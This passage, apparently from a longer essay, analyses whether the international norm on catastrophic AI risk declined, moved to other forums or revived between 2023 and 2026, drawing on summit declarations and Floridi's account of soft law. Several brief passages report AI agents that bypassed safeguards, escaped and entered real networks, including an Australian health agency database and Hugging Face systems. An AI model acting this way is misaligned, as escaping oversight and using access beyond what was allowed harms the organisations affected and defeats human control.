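The history of thresholds best fits dormancy. Governments and companies had expected the Paris summit to define thresholds "that would require mitigations at the international level", in the words of TVC News, although the Seoul ministers had promised only to work towards proposals. The idea then disappeared from two summit texts. It returned in more ambitious form in the Call for Control, which included an international institution that would convene states when a model crosses a threshold. In the meantime, governments had left safety a small place in the Paris text, which called for a "global reflection", quoted by ThePrint, on a list of questions that began with safety and also covered sustainable development, human rights, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

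One objection to the dormancy reading is that the norm remained active during those nineteen months. The European Union published its code of practice, two American states passed laws, and Bengio's team produced a second report. Only the summit declarations stopped affirming it. Someone who favours the dormancy reading could reply that it concerns the international norm, and that a California statute is not the act of a sovereign state. But the American government openly rejected joint action, and a norm counts as dormant only if nobody repudiates it. The dormancy reading therefore has to exclude the United States, the most important state.

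Timing is also a problem, because nobody in January 2026 could have told a dormant norm from an abandoned one, and any later revival makes the earlier silence look like dormancy. The argument therefore depends heavily on its weakest premise, that governments resumed the same norm in autumn 2026. The signatories of the Paris Call named the companies' Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for it, but not the Bletchley Declaration or the ministers' statement.

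### The argument for shallow acceptance

If governments never accepted the norm in more than words, there was nothing to reverse or revive:

1. A state has firmly accepted a norm only if it has borne some cost for it or bound itself to do so.
2. In 2023 and 2024 most governments accepted the norm without spending money, changing a law or limiting a company.
3. When the norm began to demand something, they did not deliver it. They agreed no thresholds and imposed no penalty on the companies that missed the Seoul deadline.
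4. Therefore, most governments never firmly accepted the norm.

Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, gives this reading a theoretical basis. He divides soft law, meaning rules without legal force, into iterative soft law, which prepares the way for binding rules, and substitutive soft law, which replaces them. Decades of non-binding data protection frameworks, for example, prepared the way for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. He compares the result of substitution to monetary inflation, because if governments keep issuing declarations without more power to enforce them, each new one changes expectations and behavior less. The public may also feel protected and stop pressing for real regulation.

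Floridi suggests four signs that a text is iterative:

- It has a review mechanism or an expiry date.
- It is explicitly a preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It creates some duty to monitor or report.

He considers the declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi mostly substitutive. The Bletchley Declaration shows the first sign faintly at most, by promising another meeting. The Paris Call does somewhat better because it divides tasks between policymakers and developers and commits signatories to publishing evaluation results, but it has no review date or planned binding successor. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* adds that the call gives no international authority the power to order a halt and does not resolve how anyone would stop a system spread across many servers.

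Floridi's account fits the weakness of the texts better than their sequence. He describes the Paris summit of 2025 as a third pledge of cooperation on AI safety, after Bletchley and Seoul, but its signatories had almost entirely dropped the subject. Governments stopped raising the alarm that year rather than raising it too often, and when they raised it again in 2026, ministers responded more strongly than in 2023. Floridi says that evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would refute him. Velasco and colleagues provide partial evidence of this by reporting that the EU's code of practice built on commitments from the earlier summits. The evidence is only partial because a European code is not an agreement between the world's governments.

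Floridi notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, twelve and twenty-three years after the first nuclear explosions. Three years of declarations on AI might seem unremarkable by comparison. But he argues that AI develops much faster than nuclear technology did, and that the powers best able to unite the various bodies have the least reason to do so. Trump's refusals since then support the second point.

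The strongest objection to the shallow reading is that several important governments made sacrifices to act on the norm. Biden imposed reporting duties on American companies two days before Bletchley. Britain has funded a testing institute under three prime ministers, and the European Union passed a law. These exceptions include the governments with the most to lose by acting, so they count for more than a few exceptions normally would.

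The premise about sacrifice is doubtful for the remaining countries. Rwanda has no frontier developer to regulate, so it could not have shown its commitment by restraining one. Countries without landmines also gave up little by supporting the Ottawa treaty, and few people would call their acceptance insincere for that reason. Agreement that required little of a government does not show whether it would have accepted more, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat the strength of a norm as a matter of degree in any case. The shallow-acceptance reading is more convincing for governments that could have acted at some sacrifice and did not, which also include Britain because of its long-delayed law on the most powerful models.

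### The argument for a move to other forums

The last of the four readings treats the summits as one venue among several:

1. A norm has moved if other bodies take over the commitments that its original forum drops.
2. The summits dropped catastrophic risk in 2025.
3. The United Nations, the network of safety institutes, the G7, the American and Chinese governments, and domestic legislatures have since dealt with it.
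4. Together these bodies apply the same standard to the states that matter.
5. Therefore, the norm moved and did not decline.

Velasco and colleagues anticipated this before the Paris summit, writing that parallel efforts with different scopes and members were emerging and could cause political attention to the series to wane and its focus to drift. By autumn 2026 the Center on International Cooperation found AI governance moving at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the United Nations' universal processes, where the other efforts might eventually meet. Days before the General Assembly opened, Guterres used the kind of language no summit host had used since Sunak, naming "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

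Legislatures have also taken up the duty outside the summits. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In explaining these rules, European legislators referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase also used in the Bletchley Declaration. California's law is more exact than any summit text. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws. These laws are the best evidence that the duty has become more than words, but they bind developers only within the jurisdictions of the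 EU and three American states, and they do not commit the United States as a country to anything.

Several of the venues that supposedly took over the summits' work on catastrophic risk existed before the summits moved away from it. The G7's Hiroshima process dates from 2023, the AI Act from 2024, and the network of institutes from November 2024. They developed alongside the summits and did not inherit their work. The UN scientific panel is a better example of a transfer, since the General Assembly established it in August 2025 and the Paris signatories had supported the plan. Even so, more than a year passed before the panel published its brief on loss of control.

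The weakest premise is that these bodies together provide the same standard for the states that matter. Each covers only part of the norm. The network compares tests but sets no limits, and China is not a member. The Security Council discussed the danger without committing anyone to a response. The American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other but have no working channel. In the G7, the United States delayed the French plan for a joint group. Floridi calls such an arrangement a regime complex, in which overlapping institutions deal with one subject and none has authority over the others. A powerful state can then choose the least demanding forum.

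Many of the states that met at Bletchley have found a new forum for AI security in the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, but it does not deal with catastrophic accidents or misuse by their own companies' customers. It was meant to prevent theft by hostile actors and keep an advantage. The United States argued in its announcement that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone" (quoted in The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Six days earlier, the signatories of the Paris Call had given nearly the same reason, that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks" (text published by the Government of the Netherlands). Nine of the ten San Francisco signatories had been at Bletchley, compared with three of the six governments on the shorter list for the Paris Call.

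### A revival or a new emergence

All four readings assume that the calls of autumn 2026 are part of the norm's history since 2023. They might instead be the start of a new norm that governments would have proposed after the July attack on Hugging Face even without the Bletchley summit.

Reports differ on what prompted the Call for Control. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from people at AI companies, according to A News. The website cash.ch attributed the initiative to reports of systems that had bypassed their safeguards and entered real networks. The leaders mention both in their text. The difference matters because the incidents were new, while company executives had been issuing warnings since 2023, so a call that answers those warnings continues an old campaign.

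Finnemore and Sikkink's example of smoking may be instructive. A campaign against smoking already existed, but the norm gained force suddenly when people learned that second-hand smoke directly harms bystanders. The incidents of 2026 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test, and neither had the Australian health agency whose database an agent entered. If governments were drawing on the earlier norm when they responded, the autumn calls would be a revival of it with a new cause.

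The membership of the new coalitions offers some evidence of continuity with the earlier summits. Ten of the first 20 endorsers of the Call for Control had been at Bletchley, compared with about three expected in a random selection of 20 United Nations members. The comparison overstates the continuity, because rich and diplomatically active countries tend to join any such coalition. Personnel and institutions also carried over. Bengio, Altman and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, briefed the Security Council. LawZero and AI Safety Connect signed the Paris Call alongside the companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Burnham offered the meeting the British institute's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the signatories plan to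 use the network that grew out of Seoul.

The choice of sponsors suggests a fresh start instead. Finland and Norway took no part at Bletchley, and they chose the United Nations over the summit series. The Paris Call's omission of the Bletchley Declaration is also easier to explain if the call was intended as a fresh start.

Governments' later conduct could settle whether the calls revive the old norm, begin a new one or only react to particular incidents. In a revival, governments would hold one another to what they accepted in 2023 and 2024, for example by asking Washington why it no longer supports the scientific report, or by returning to the unfinished work on thresholds at Geneva in June 2027. If the norm is new, they will cite the events of July 2026 as their reason to act and treat the earlier declarations as background. A year in which no agent escapes would be especially informative.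 If governments lost interest during that year, the calls were probably a reaction to particular incidents.
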